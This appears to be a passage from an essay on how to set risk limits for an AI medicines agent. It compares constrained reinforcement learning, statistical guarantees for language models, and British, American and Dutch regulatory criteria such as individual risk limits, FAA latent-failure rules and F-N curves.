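In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object to positive budgets when any violation is a catastrophe. They accept them for wear or battery use, where an occasional excess does little harm, but see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure. They also argue that a positive budget confuses the definition of the problem with a setting that developers tune to make training work. When they gave existing methods a budget of 15 instead of 0, the methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward.

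When the cost budget is zero, constraining the expected cost is equivalent to requiring zero cost almost surely, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if the chance of any cost is zero. In practice, training under this constraint can make the agent so cautious that it achieves nothing. SB-TRPO therefore requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction, 75% in the main experiments, of the largest cost reduction available within a small change of policy, so that the rest of the change can improve reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the researchers proved that an idealised version of the method reaches the lowest possible cost, and then the best reward available at that cost.

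The trained robots were still far from zero violations. On the four hardest tasks, between 66% and 79% of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations. The range for CPO was 77% to 93%, but its reward was negative on all four tasks. The researchers therefore recommend extra safeguards once a policy is in use. Their argument is convincing about what to aim for during training, but somebody still has to decide whether a policy that violates its limits in a fifth or a third of episodes is fit to release. A ban on any chance of a death would also rule out Deployments A, B and C, and probably every useful version of the medicines agent.

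One possible safeguard is a limit on each step, which a separate program enforces while the agent runs:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ τₜ

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) sets the limit for each step, τₜ, by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left, and lowers it further in heavy or fast-changing traffic. If the policy proposes an action above the limit, the program substitutes a safer one. No step can use more than an equal share of what remains, so the total stays within the budget in every run, provided that the program estimates costs correctly and a safe alternative always exists.

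In four driving simulations, this shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The guarantee did not rule out collisions, because it limited a measure of closeness to other vehicles. Tomashevskiy also shows that if the shield intervenes in at most a share η of steps, and replacing an action changes the immediate reward by at most Δ, total discounted reward changes by no more than ηΔ/(1 − γ). With η at 1%, Δ at 1 and γ at 0.99, the change is at most 1.

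The rule becomes very strict when harm comes in whole units. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, it allows at most 0.025 units of harm on the first step. If each violation counts as 1 unit, the program blocks every violation until about the last 25 steps. For the medicines agent, the safe alternative might be to pass a decision to a pharmacist, which would take up pharmacists' time.

### Guarantees from test data and reference models

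Developers of language models often ask for statistical evidence about a finished model. HC-RLHF tests whether the mean cost is probably within the limit, so the policy with ten bad episodes in 100 could still pass.

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with a 10% tolerance for error, and it never returned a model whose mean cost broke the limit. It also didn't seem to make models less helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. A more likely drawback is that HC-RLHF returns no model when data are scarce. The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in testing, and people who reword harmful requests to get past a model's defences can break that assumption.

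Conformal risk control, a method from statistics, adjusts a safety setting on a finished model. For the medicines agent, the setting *s* could be how confident it must be before changing a dose without asking a pharmacist. The developer collects *n* test cases and gives each a loss Lᵢ(s) between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting gets stricter. The method picks the least strict setting that satisfies

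(L₁(s) + … + Lₙ(s) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. If the next case comes from the same source as the test cases, its expected loss is at most α, whatever the distribution. This expectation is an average over both the draw of test cases and the next case. With 999 test cases and α at 5%, the setting may fail on at most 49 of them. A stricter setting means more work for pharmacists, and limiting rare harms takes a lot of data. For a limit of 1 in 10 million, the developer would need about 10 million cases without a single failure.

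A dominance constraint compares the new model with a reference model. First-order stochastic dominance requires the new model's cost to be no higher at every quantile:

Q_new(u) ≤ Q_ref(u) for every u between 0 and 1

The new model's median response must be no worse than the reference model's median, its worst 1% no worse than the reference's worst 1%, and so on. The mean and CVaR at every level then improve or stay the same. But this ensures safety only relative to the reference. If the reference model has a cost of 100 in 20% of episodes, the example policy meets the requirement while still failing in 10%.

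Chittepu and colleagues built Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) on this idea, but its training constraint is looser. It adds up the improvements over all quantiles, ignores quantiles that got worse, and requires the total to reach a set amount, 10 in their experiments. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, and the new model has a cost of −20 in 90% of responses and 50 in the rest. The improvements total 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the new model passes even though its worst tenth is worse, which resembles safety compensation. RAD can reduce the problem by giving the upper quantiles more weight, and the new model in this example fails if all the weight goes on the worst tenth.

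In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, a cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 88% to 97% for seven versions of RAD. The version weighted towards CVaR had the highest share of safe responses. Its worst responses had lower costs than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher, and it won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. Four of the other versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

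### Why one random task cannot separate the deployments

Researchers normally apply all of these constraints to the cost of a single episode or response. In the medicines example, the natural equivalent is a single task. Suppose the company picks one task at random from a year's 10 billion and scores it 1 if it kills the user and 0 if it does not.

In Deployment A, every task has a 1 in 10 million chance of scoring 1. The overall chance is the same in Deployment B, where a task has a 1 in 100 chance of belonging to somebody with impaired kidneys and, if it does, a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fatal. It is also the same in Deployment C, where there is a 1 in 100 chance that the year contains the shared fault. In such a year, 100,000 of the 10 billion tasks are fatal, or 1 in 100,000.

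The score therefore has the same distribution in all three deployments, so any criterion that depends only on this distribution gives the same result for all three. Chittepu and colleagues use the term "law-invariant" for a family of such measures that includes the mean and CVaR. Chance constraints and dominance over a fixed reference model also depend only on the distribution. Averaging over only the worst 10% of tasks multiplies the figure by ten, to 1 in a million, for every deployment.

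To tell the deployments apart, the company has to apply CVaR to a different quantity. It can calculate each user's yearly risk and take CVaR over users, or add up each year's deaths and take CVaR over years.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, over tasks | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that a task is fatal | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
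| CVaR, worst 10% of tasks | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| CVaR, worst 1% of users, by yearly risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of years, by deaths | about 1,080 | about 1,080 | 100,000 |

For users, the company must first average over chance to find each person's risk, and only then look at the people with the highest risk. If it instead scored each user 1 for dying during the year and 0 for surviving, a random user would score 1 with probability 1 in 10,000 in every deployment, and the difference between deployments would vanish again. Finding each person's risk is harder than it looks, because the company has to estimate risks, whereas it can count deaths.

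These figures also depend on the size of the tail. Deployment B's figure drops to 1 in 1,000 over the worst 10% of users, because nine-tenths of that group face no risk. Deployment C's figure drops to 10,000 deaths over the worst 10% of years. If the agent endangered only one user in 10,000, even the worst 1% would contain mostly safe people. Legal limits on individual risk avoid this dilution because they apply to a particular person or kind of person.

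Standard robot experiments would probably not expose a problem like Deployment C's, no matter how many episodes they included. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, for instance, the simulator created a new layout for each episode, so no single fault could affect thousands of episodes at once.

### Marginal and conditional guarantees

Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over all cases, and conditional if it holds within each kind of case. Deployment B's marginal risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, but its conditional risk is 1 in 100 for users with impaired kidneys and zero for everyone else. In Deployment C, each user's risk after a bad update is also 1 in 100, but a bad update exposes all 10 million users at once.

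A conditional limit could catch either problem if the developer conditions on the right variable. Separating users by health would miss the problem in Deployment C, and separating years by whether an update failed would miss the one in Deployment B. With an almost-sure constraint, the developer doesn't have to choose a variable, because the constraint covers every case with a nonzero probability. HC-RLHF, RAD and conformal risk control, in the forms described here, are all marginal over prompts or cases.

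*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a conditional limit can reduce reward. A planner faces two equally likely situations and may violate a safety constraint at most 5% of the time. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 and never violates the constraint in the first situation, but violates it 10% of the time in the second. Its average violation rate is exactly 5%, so a marginal limit allows it in both situations. A conditional limit rules it out in the second, where the planner has to defer the decision and earns only 0.3. The mean reward falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

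They found the same pattern in a simulator with five scenarios. One method that limited the average could meet its budget and still violate the limit in a single scenario almost four times as often as allowed. Their own method kept its estimated violation rate within 5% in every scenario and earned about as much reward as the best of the other constrained methods. A conditional guarantee may therefore sacrifice little reward in practice, at least when the developer has named a handful of scenarios in advance.

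Each condition needs its own evidence, however. Bagci and colleagues calculate that a learner needs at least 59 trials in a situation, all without a violation, to show with 95% confidence that a plan violates a limit there at most 5% of the time. A learner that always defers never collects those trials, so nobody can tell from its perfect safety record whether a safe and useful plan exists.

To show that the medicines agent stays within the budget for people with impaired kidneys, the company would need about 30 million tasks from that group alone without a death. The group brings only 1% of the tasks, so the test would take more than three and a half months instead of little more than a day.

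## Limits on the risk to any one person

Regulators of hazardous industries use individual risk limits, which are conditional limits on the risk to a given person or kind of person. Britain's are worth studying because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its reasons along with its figures.

### The British limits and the reasons for them

Three yearly risks of death serve as boundaries:

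| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | A comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should normally face | Riskier jobs in risky industries, such as work at a coalface |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 1 million | The top of the broadly acceptable region, for workers and the public | Being electrocuted at home |

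HSE based the first figure on the risks that workers already ran. About 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced more. HSE noted that people expect risks imposed by others to be very low compared with those they choose, and concluded that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times stricter. The lowest figure marks a risk that adds little to the ordinary dangers of life. Such a risk does not change how people behave, as long as there is some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions.

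A limit based on existing practice can carry over that practice's faults. Miners may have accepted dangerous work because they had little choice. The factor of ten is also a judgement. Michael Barnes, the Hinkley Point inspector, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept its general limit but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it thought could meet it.

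The standard is stricter still for new housing near chemical plants. HSE advises against most significant developments where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, and raises no safety objection below 1 in a million. It is stricter here because refusing permission costs relatively little, while making an existing neighbourhood safer can be expensive. By the same reasoning, a regulator might hold an AI agent to a stricter standard before launch than after millions of people depend on it.

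HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". As evidence, it gives death rates for 1999/2000 of 1 in 12,984 in farming and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction. But these are averages over whole industries, and its own earlier document put the risk for some roofworkers and coalface workers close to 1 in 1,000. Its stronger reasons are that public concern usually forces action before a risk reaches the limit, and that the limits were an international compromise for the activities that are hardest to control.

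A limit can matter in principle even if it rarely applies. HSE calls such limits "equity-based" because they start from the premise that everybody has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Benefits to other people do not normally justify exceeding the limits.

### The hypothetical person

An assessor applying a limit on individual risk has to decide whose risk to calculate. HSE normally uses a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it, or someone who lives at a particular spot or follows a particular pattern of life.

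Assessing real people would be slow, because their health, age and habits differ, and it would be hard to draw general lessons from the results. It would also be too late in some cases, since British law lets the regulator act before anybody is in danger. For a nuclear plant, assessors might therefore construct three people:

- a child who is always in the nearest home, to assess direct radiation from normal operation
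- someone who regularly eats as much as is plausible of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges
- someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release, in the worst weather for it

Each hypothetical profile combines habits that few real people have, so the calculation is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. Assessors must still check that the profiles cover real people. If the precautions do not protect somebody who is more vulnerable than the hypothetical person, the operator may need stronger ones.

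Without a fixed exposure, an employer could keep each worker's risk low by replacing workers every few months, even though the job stayed just as dangerous. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person who stays in the job. For some chemicals, that person is assumed to be in good health and to work exactly forty hours a week.

One hypothetical user of the medicines agent might have severely impaired kidneys, take several medicines that the kidneys clear from the body, and have nobody to check the agent's decisions. Another might be healthy but use the agent far more than most people do.

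### From a risk per task to a risk per year

The company's budget applies to tasks, whereas the British limits apply to a person over a year. If each task independently has a probability *p* of killing the user, the chance that a user who brings *n* tasks dies during the year is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np

The yearly risk is approximately *np* as long as *np* is small. With *p* at 1 in 10 million per task and *n* at 1,000 tasks a year, the yearly risk is about 1 in 10,000. If tasks differ in danger, the yearly risk is roughly the sum of their separate probabilities.

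Heavy users therefore face more risk even when every task is equally safe. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million users each bring 10,000 tasks a year and the others each bring about 909, so the total is still 10 billion. The company still causes one expected death per 10 million tasks, which exactly meets its budget. But each heavy user's yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000, ten times the British limit for the public.

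The same thing can happen to everyone as an agent becomes more useful. If all users went from 1,000 to 10,000 tasks a year, each person's risk would rise tenfold and expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, without breaching the budget. To keep a yearly limit *L* for someone with *n* tasks a year, the company has to limit the risk per task to about *L*/*n*, and lower that limit as *n* grows. For someone with 1,000 tasks a year, a broadly acceptable yearly risk of 1 in a million allows one death per billion tasks, a hundredth of what the company's budget allows.

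### The three deployments under the limit

Deployments A and C just meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. Deployment B exposes 100,000 people to a risk of 1 in 100, which is 100 times that limit and ten times what HSE would normally tolerate for workers. Applying the limit therefore reveals a problem with Deployment B that the expected-cost budget did not.

The limit on individual risk also takes no account of how many people face the maximum risk. To comply in Deployment B, the company would have to cut the exposed users' risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, which would reduce deaths from 1,000 a year to about 10. In Deployment A, the same limit allows 1,000 deaths a year. HSE recognised this weakness and wrote that individual risk is not an adequate measure of total risk. It expected most neighbours of a modern nuclear station to face a risk of about 1 in a million, and only a handful to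 face slightly more than 1 in 100,000, whereas all 10 million users in Deployment A face the maximum the limit allows.

Meeting the limit is therefore only a minimum requirement. The company would still have a duty to reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable, and Deployment C would also have to pass any separate test for accidents that kill many people.

The comparison with an industrial plant is also imperfect, because HSE set the public limit for risks imposed on people "in the wider interest of society", whereas users choose the agent for their own benefit. Somebody who knows the danger may reasonably accept more of it, as a rock climber does, but a kidney patient who has never heard of the dosing errors has not made that choice.

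### Flights that start with a hidden fault

Aviation has its own version of the problem with averages. To certify an airliner in the United States, a manufacturer must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the worse the effects of a failure would be, the less likely it is. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, puts approximate numbers on this:

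| Failure condition | Possible effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 ("remote") |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million ("extremely remote") |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion ("extremely improbable") |

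These are averages over an aircraft model's flights, and a particular flight can be far more dangerous. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that helped control a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing. The contamination and a short circuit together caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and 223 people died in the crash.

The FAA cited this accident in 2022 when it proposed new limits on "specific risk", which is the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition, such as a hidden fault. "Average risk" is the risk on a typical flight across all aircraft of the same model.

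The average risk can be much lower than the risk on a particular flight. Suppose a catastrophe requires a hidden fault in a backup and then a failure of the main system. If the backup is faulty on 1 flight in a million and the main system fails once per 1,000 flight hours, the average probability of catastrophe is 1 in a billion per hour. But passengers on a flight with a faulty backup face a risk of 1 in 1,000 per hour. The average is the same if the backup is faulty on 1 flight in 10 and the main system fails once per 100 million hours, but then a tenth of all flights take off in a state where a failure of the main system alone would cause a catastrophe.

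The final rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), limits both possibilities. It covers catastrophes that result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. For each one, the manufacturer must show that:

- it is impractical to make the system more tolerant of faults, for instance by adding a monitor
- once any single hidden failure has occurred, the average probability that later, active failures will cause the catastrophe is "remote"
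- the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000

Manufacturers must eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise minimize how long they stay hidden. This requirement doesn't apply if the system would still meet the ordinary limits for catastrophic and hazardous failures with the hidden failure already present.

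The average limit of 1 in a billion still applies, so a manufacturer cannot use both new allowances in full. In the FAA's simple example, if the hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second failure must have a probability of about 1 in a million per flight hour. If the second failure is ten times as likely, the limit for the hidden one falls to 1 in 10,000.

The stated reasons for both numbers are largely practical. An advisory group recommended "remote" because typical components in such systems were already about that reliable, and a stricter standard could have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with an acceptable safety record. The group chose 1 in 1,000 because specialists in flight controls and thrust reversers considered it achievable, and safety data showed that hidden failures very rarely exceeded it. The FAA agreed, but rejected the group's wording, "on the order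 of" 1 in 1,000, because it wanted a clear limit. Like the British limit for workers, these figures reflect what an industry could already do. They stop a manufacturer from doing much worse, but they don't show that passengers would accept the risk.

The probability that a hidden failure is present depends on how often it occurs and how long it lasts. MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk*, a commentary by an aviation practitioner, describes a hypothetical fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics check for it every 10 flights, the fleet makes about 70 flights with the fault present. If they check every 10,000 flights, the number is about 70,000, even though the fault arises no more often.

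An AI agent can have hidden faults as well. Suppose the medicines agent proposes a fatal action once in 10,000 tasks. A separate program, the checker, blocks all of these actions unless it has silently stopped working, which happens 1/1,000 of the time. On average, one task in 10 million is fatal, so the company meets its budget. But anyone who uses the agent while the checker is down faces 1,000 times the average risk per task. A limit on specific risk would require the company to monitor the checker or make the agent safer even without the checker.

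Aviation rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Deployment C would fail that test, because one bad update could kill 100,000 people.

None of these rules caps a passenger's yearly risk, and somebody who flies 500 hours a year faces about a hundred times the risk of somebody who flies five. But a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* does separate the risk to individuals from the total. When a problem appears in aircraft already in service, engineers estimate both the expected deaths across the fleet and the chance per flight hour that a given person on board is fatally injured. A fault that affects only a few aircraft may be expected to cause few deaths across the fleet and still be very dangerous to the people who fly on them.

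### An average over the neighbours

Some regulators do set goals for the risk to an average person. In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical goals for nuclear power plants. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be no more than 0.1% of the total from all other causes.

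The NRC uses an average, but only over a small group of people close to the hazard. For prompt deaths, the group is people within a mile of the site boundary, and if nobody lives there, assessors assume that somebody lives one mile away. That imaginary neighbour is much like the hypothetical person used in Britain. The equivalent for Deployment B would be an average over people with impaired kidneys, which would show their risk of 1 in 100. An average over all users would be more like averaging a plant's risk over the whole country.

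Under the NRC's approach, a neighbour who is unusually vulnerable to radiation could still face a higher risk than the goal suggests, because the goal is set for someone average in age and other risk factors. But the goal is demanding. Americans' risk of accidental death was roughly 1 in 2,000 a year at the time, so 0.1% of it was about 1 in 2 million. Deployment A meets the British limit, but its risk would be 200 times that figure. The level of a limit can matter as much as whether it applies to the average person or the most exposed one.

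### Which group a person belongs to

A more basic difficulty is that one person can have several different risks, depending on which facts about the person an assessor uses. In the British figures that HSE used, a man of 60 had about a 1 in 65 chance of dying within a year, and a woman of 60 about 1 in 110. Each figure would change if the assessor also knew whether the person smoked, and again if the assessor knew their blood pressure. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, because every person belongs to many groups and the probability depends on which group it is taken from.

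In Deployment B, even the kidney patients' risk of 1 in 100 could be an average. Suppose all the fatal errors involve one medicine, which only 10,000 of these patients take. Those 10,000 then face a risk of 1 in 10, and the other 90,000 face none.

Choosing the narrowest possible group does not solve the problem. Even in Deployment A, the agent may misread a label because of a particular combination of words in a user's records. If the description of each user included such details, a few users would be almost certain to die and the others would be safe, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 on everybody's risk would ban any foreseeable death. The limit becomes an average over all users again if the description is broad enough.

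Regulators settle this by convention, defining groups in advance by features that affect people's exposure to the hazard or how badly it would harm them. HSE wants enough hypothetical persons to cover everyone exposed, with extra assessments where necessary for vulnerable groups, particular places or "a slice of time". The operator of a nuclear plant has to justify each definition, which makes it harder to define a group in a way that hides the danger.

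Regulators also avoid making the groups too narrow. The British limit for workers applies to any "substantial category" of workers over a large part of a working life, and exceptional groups may exceed it. The FAA's handbook for aircraft in service lets engineers calculate individual risk for the most dangerous flights, but only if the high values they combine are expected to occur together on a reasonable number of real flights. HSE warns that basing decisions on unrealistic worst cases overstates risks, alarms the public and can cost far more than the safety is worth.

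These conventions make the limit usable, though a different choice of groups could still change the result. For the medicines agent, grouping patients by kidney function is an easy choice, since doctors already measure it and adjust doses for it. Once the company knows, or could readily find out, that kidney function affects the risk, it has no excuse for averaging the risk across those groups.

Smaller groups are harder to check. A group of 1,000 users with a rare condition would generate only a million tasks a year, so the company would need 30 years without a death to collect the 30 million tasks its test requires. It would instead have to study how the agent chooses doses for those users, much as aircraft manufacturers analyse failures too rare to count.

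## Limits on accidents that harm many people at once

Deployment C meets the British limit on individual risk, but a single failure could kill 100,000 people. A regulator who wants to rule that out needs a separate limit on large accidents. British and Dutch regulators set this limit as a point or line that a site's F-N curve should not exceed.

### The F-N curve

For each number *N*, the curve shows F(N), the yearly frequency of events that kill *N* or more people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, builds one from two possible accidents. One has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and kills 10 people, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance and kills 100. Both kill at least 10 people, so F is the sum of their probabilities, 0.011, for every *N* from 1 to 10. Only the second kills more than 10, so F drops to 0.001 for *N* from 11 to 100, and to zero beyond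 100.

The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths a year:

F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … = expected deaths a year

An accident that kills *k* people counts towards F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(k), so it adds its frequency to the sum *k* times. In the textbook's example, the sum is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2 deaths a year. Multiplying the deaths in each kind of accident by its frequency gives the same total, 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.2.

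In Deployment A, every death is a separate event, so F(1) is 1,000 a year and F is zero for two or more deaths. In Deployment C, F is 0.01 for every *N* from 1 to 100,000. The curves have very different shapes, but an expected-cost budget limits only the area under them, which is 1,000 for both.

Deployment B has the same curve as Deployment A, with about 1,000 separate deaths a year. The curve shows how many people die in the same accident but not who they are, so it cannot show that kidney patients bear all the risk.

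The curve also depends on what counts as one event. If the company grouped all of a year's misread labels into one event because the same model misread them, Deployment A would look like a disaster that kills about 1,000 people every year. This question seldom comes up for chemical plants, because an explosion has an obvious time and place. For an AI agent, a regulator would have to define an event, perhaps as all the deaths that follow from one trigger, such as a bad update.

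### From Farmer's line to the British and Dutch criteria

F. R. Farmer, a British reactor-safety specialist, proposed an early version of these limits in 1967, as Griesmeyer and Okrent describe in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. Farmer wanted engineers to estimate the probabilities of accidents and suggested that a reactor should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year. He also drew a line showing the highest acceptable frequency for an accident of each size. The line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so an accident ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. Later British papers gave it a slope of −1.

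Farmer measured the size of an accident by how much radioactive iodine escaped, although the same release would do more harm near a city than in open country. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) showed that his line was a probability density, so it limited accidents of about a given size, whereas an F-N limit covers all accidents of that size or larger. Many different accidents could each stay just below such a line and still add up to a large risk, but Farmer expected only a few to come near it.

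In the late 1970s G. H. Kinchin, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed limits on deaths instead. He suggested the total risk of immediate deaths from Britain's reactors should be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites. He assumed the country would have 100 reactors and allowed each a hundredth of that risk.

The British criterion for chemical sites is based on the case of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a group of hazardous installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. HSE used that judgement to set its criterion, which treats the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE applies the criterion to a "single major industrial activity" and warns that it may not be valid for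 very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) notes that the British criteria are "not laid down in law", although industry has widely accepted them for years. A company that uses its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict. HSE guidance from 2012 extends the single point into a line with a slope of −1 and puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region 100 times lower. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the single point.

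The Dutch line is steeper. As formulas, the two are:

British line: F(N) ≤ 0.01/N

Dutch line: F(N) ≤ 0.001/N², for *N* of 10 or more

The British constant is 50 deaths multiplied by 1/5,000. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of Dutch flood policy, explains that the Netherlands first developed its line for fuelling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, then applied it to all its major hazard sites. For the Dutch nuclear industry, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a limit of 0.00001/N² for accidents that kill 10 × *N* people, which is the same line.

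The Dutch line is a reference value and has never been a legal limit, unlike the Dutch limit on individual risk. A local authority could approve a site that exceeded the line, but it had to justify the decision, as well as any increase in risk below the line.

The system changed on 1 January 2024, when the Dutch government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), a decree on the living environment, took effect. The new approach relies on "attention areas", where people indoors may need extra protection from a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud. A ministry note, the Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), says the aim is for local governments to weigh safety openly and early when they plan new development. Some authorities still use the old line. The province of South Holland, in its *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024), requires a calculation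 when a development could plausibly push the risk above that line.

### How much worse is a larger accident?

The slope of a line sets how much rarer a larger accident has to be. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if the slope is −1, and 100 times as rare if it is −2. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls the first slope "risk neutral" and the second "risk averse", and gives public aversion to large numbers of deaths as the reason for the steeper slope.

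The evidence for that aversion is mixed. A review for HSE, which O'Donnell summarises, found little sign that people object to multiple deaths as such. They do react more strongly to accidents that they dread, that suggest further danger, or that they can blame on a company or the government. A second review found that most experts would consider aversion to large accidents separately from the numerical estimate of risk. But the Dutch flood study cites research in which people worried more about rare, very damaging floods than the expected yearly damage would suggest.

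A steep slope also implies extreme monetary values for large accidents. Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* that, for a system with one possible accident, a slope of −α amounts to counting *n* deaths as *n* to the power α. He values a single death at 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of −2, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 7 billion francs, and the whole accident as 7 trillion. Each death in Deployment C would count as 700 billion francs, and the whole accident as 70,000 trillion, which is more than 700 times the yearly output of the world economy.

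Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage from a large accident and including it openly. This seems sensible for the medicines agent. If 100,000 people died after a bad update, other patients might stop taking medicines they need, and hospitals might have to switch off systems they rely on. The company could estimate these harms, whereas a slope of −2 assumes that they grow in proportion to the square of the number of deaths.

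### The three deployments against the lines

| Criterion | Highest frequency allowed | Deployments A and B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| British point, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | No such events | 50 times the limit |
| British line at 100,000 deaths | 1 in 10 million a year | No such events | 100,000 times the limit |
| Dutch line at 10 deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year | No such events | 1,000 times the limit |
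| Dutch line at 100,000 deaths | 1 in 10 trillion a year | No such events | 100 billion times the limit |
| British line extended to one death | 1 in 100 a year | 100,000 times the limit | Exactly at the limit |

Only Deployment C stands out in the first four rows. The last row is less helpful because the British line, when extended to accidents that kill one person, permits one per century, while Deployments A and B have 1,000 a year.

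Deployments A and C exceed the extended line by the same factor, 100,000, at their worst point because a slope of −1 limits the expected number of deaths (frequency multiplied by deaths) when a system has only one size of accident. The British line therefore treats large accidents more severely only if it starts at some minimum number of deaths, such as HSE's 50. A slope of −2 would distinguish the two deployments even without a minimum, but it would lead to Høj's implausible values.

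The company could improve Deployment C in several ways, and the Dutch flood study shows how similar measures change an F-N curve. Stronger dikes make every flood less likely, which moves the curve down. Extra dikes that divide an area into compartments can reduce the deaths per flood, which moves the curve to the left. Better evacuation saves lives in most floods, but it doesn't remove the far end of the curve because an evacuation can fail.

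For the medicines agent, testing updates more thoroughly would be like strengthening the dikes. Sending each update to 1% of users first would be more like building compartments, but it works only if somebody notices the fault before the update goes to everybody else. Suppose somebody notices the fault in the first group nine times out of ten, after 1,000 deaths. The chance of 100,000 deaths then falls from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 1,000, which is still 10,000 times what the British line allows.

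Proving that the frequency was low enough would also be difficult. According to the flood study, estimates for rare industrial accidents can differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the engineers' judgement. Dutch authorities responded by prescribing a single model that leaves analysts little room for interpretation. This made results comparable but limited the use of information about particular sites. A regulator of AI agents would face the same choice with much less experience of accidents.

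### One site or a whole country

The British and Dutch lines apply to each site separately, so they permit far more risk across a country. If all 1,400 British sites were exactly at HSE's point, Britain would have an accident that killed 50 or more people about every three and a half years on average. An agent with 10 million users is more like an entire industry than one chemical plant, which helps explain why even Deployment A fails so badly when the line starts at one death.

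TU Delft illustrates the effect of scale with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would be expected to cause 0.01 deaths a year, and 10 million would be expected to cause 100, which the public may no longer accept.

One solution is to set a limit for the whole country and divide it among the sites, as Kinchin did with reactors. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed this national limit for an activity:

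E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year and σ(N) is their standard deviation. The committee set *k*, the weight on large accidents, at 3. The factor β depends on how voluntary the activity is and who benefits. It ranges from 0.01 for living near a factory, through 1 for driving a car, to 100 for mountain climbing.

With β at 0.03 and 1,000 independent installations, this formula gives the Dutch line of 0.001/N² for each installation. With β at 0.1 and 100 flood-prone areas, it gives 0.11/N² for each area, which is about 110 times as lenient. The right line for a site therefore depends on how many other sites there are and on why people accept the risk.

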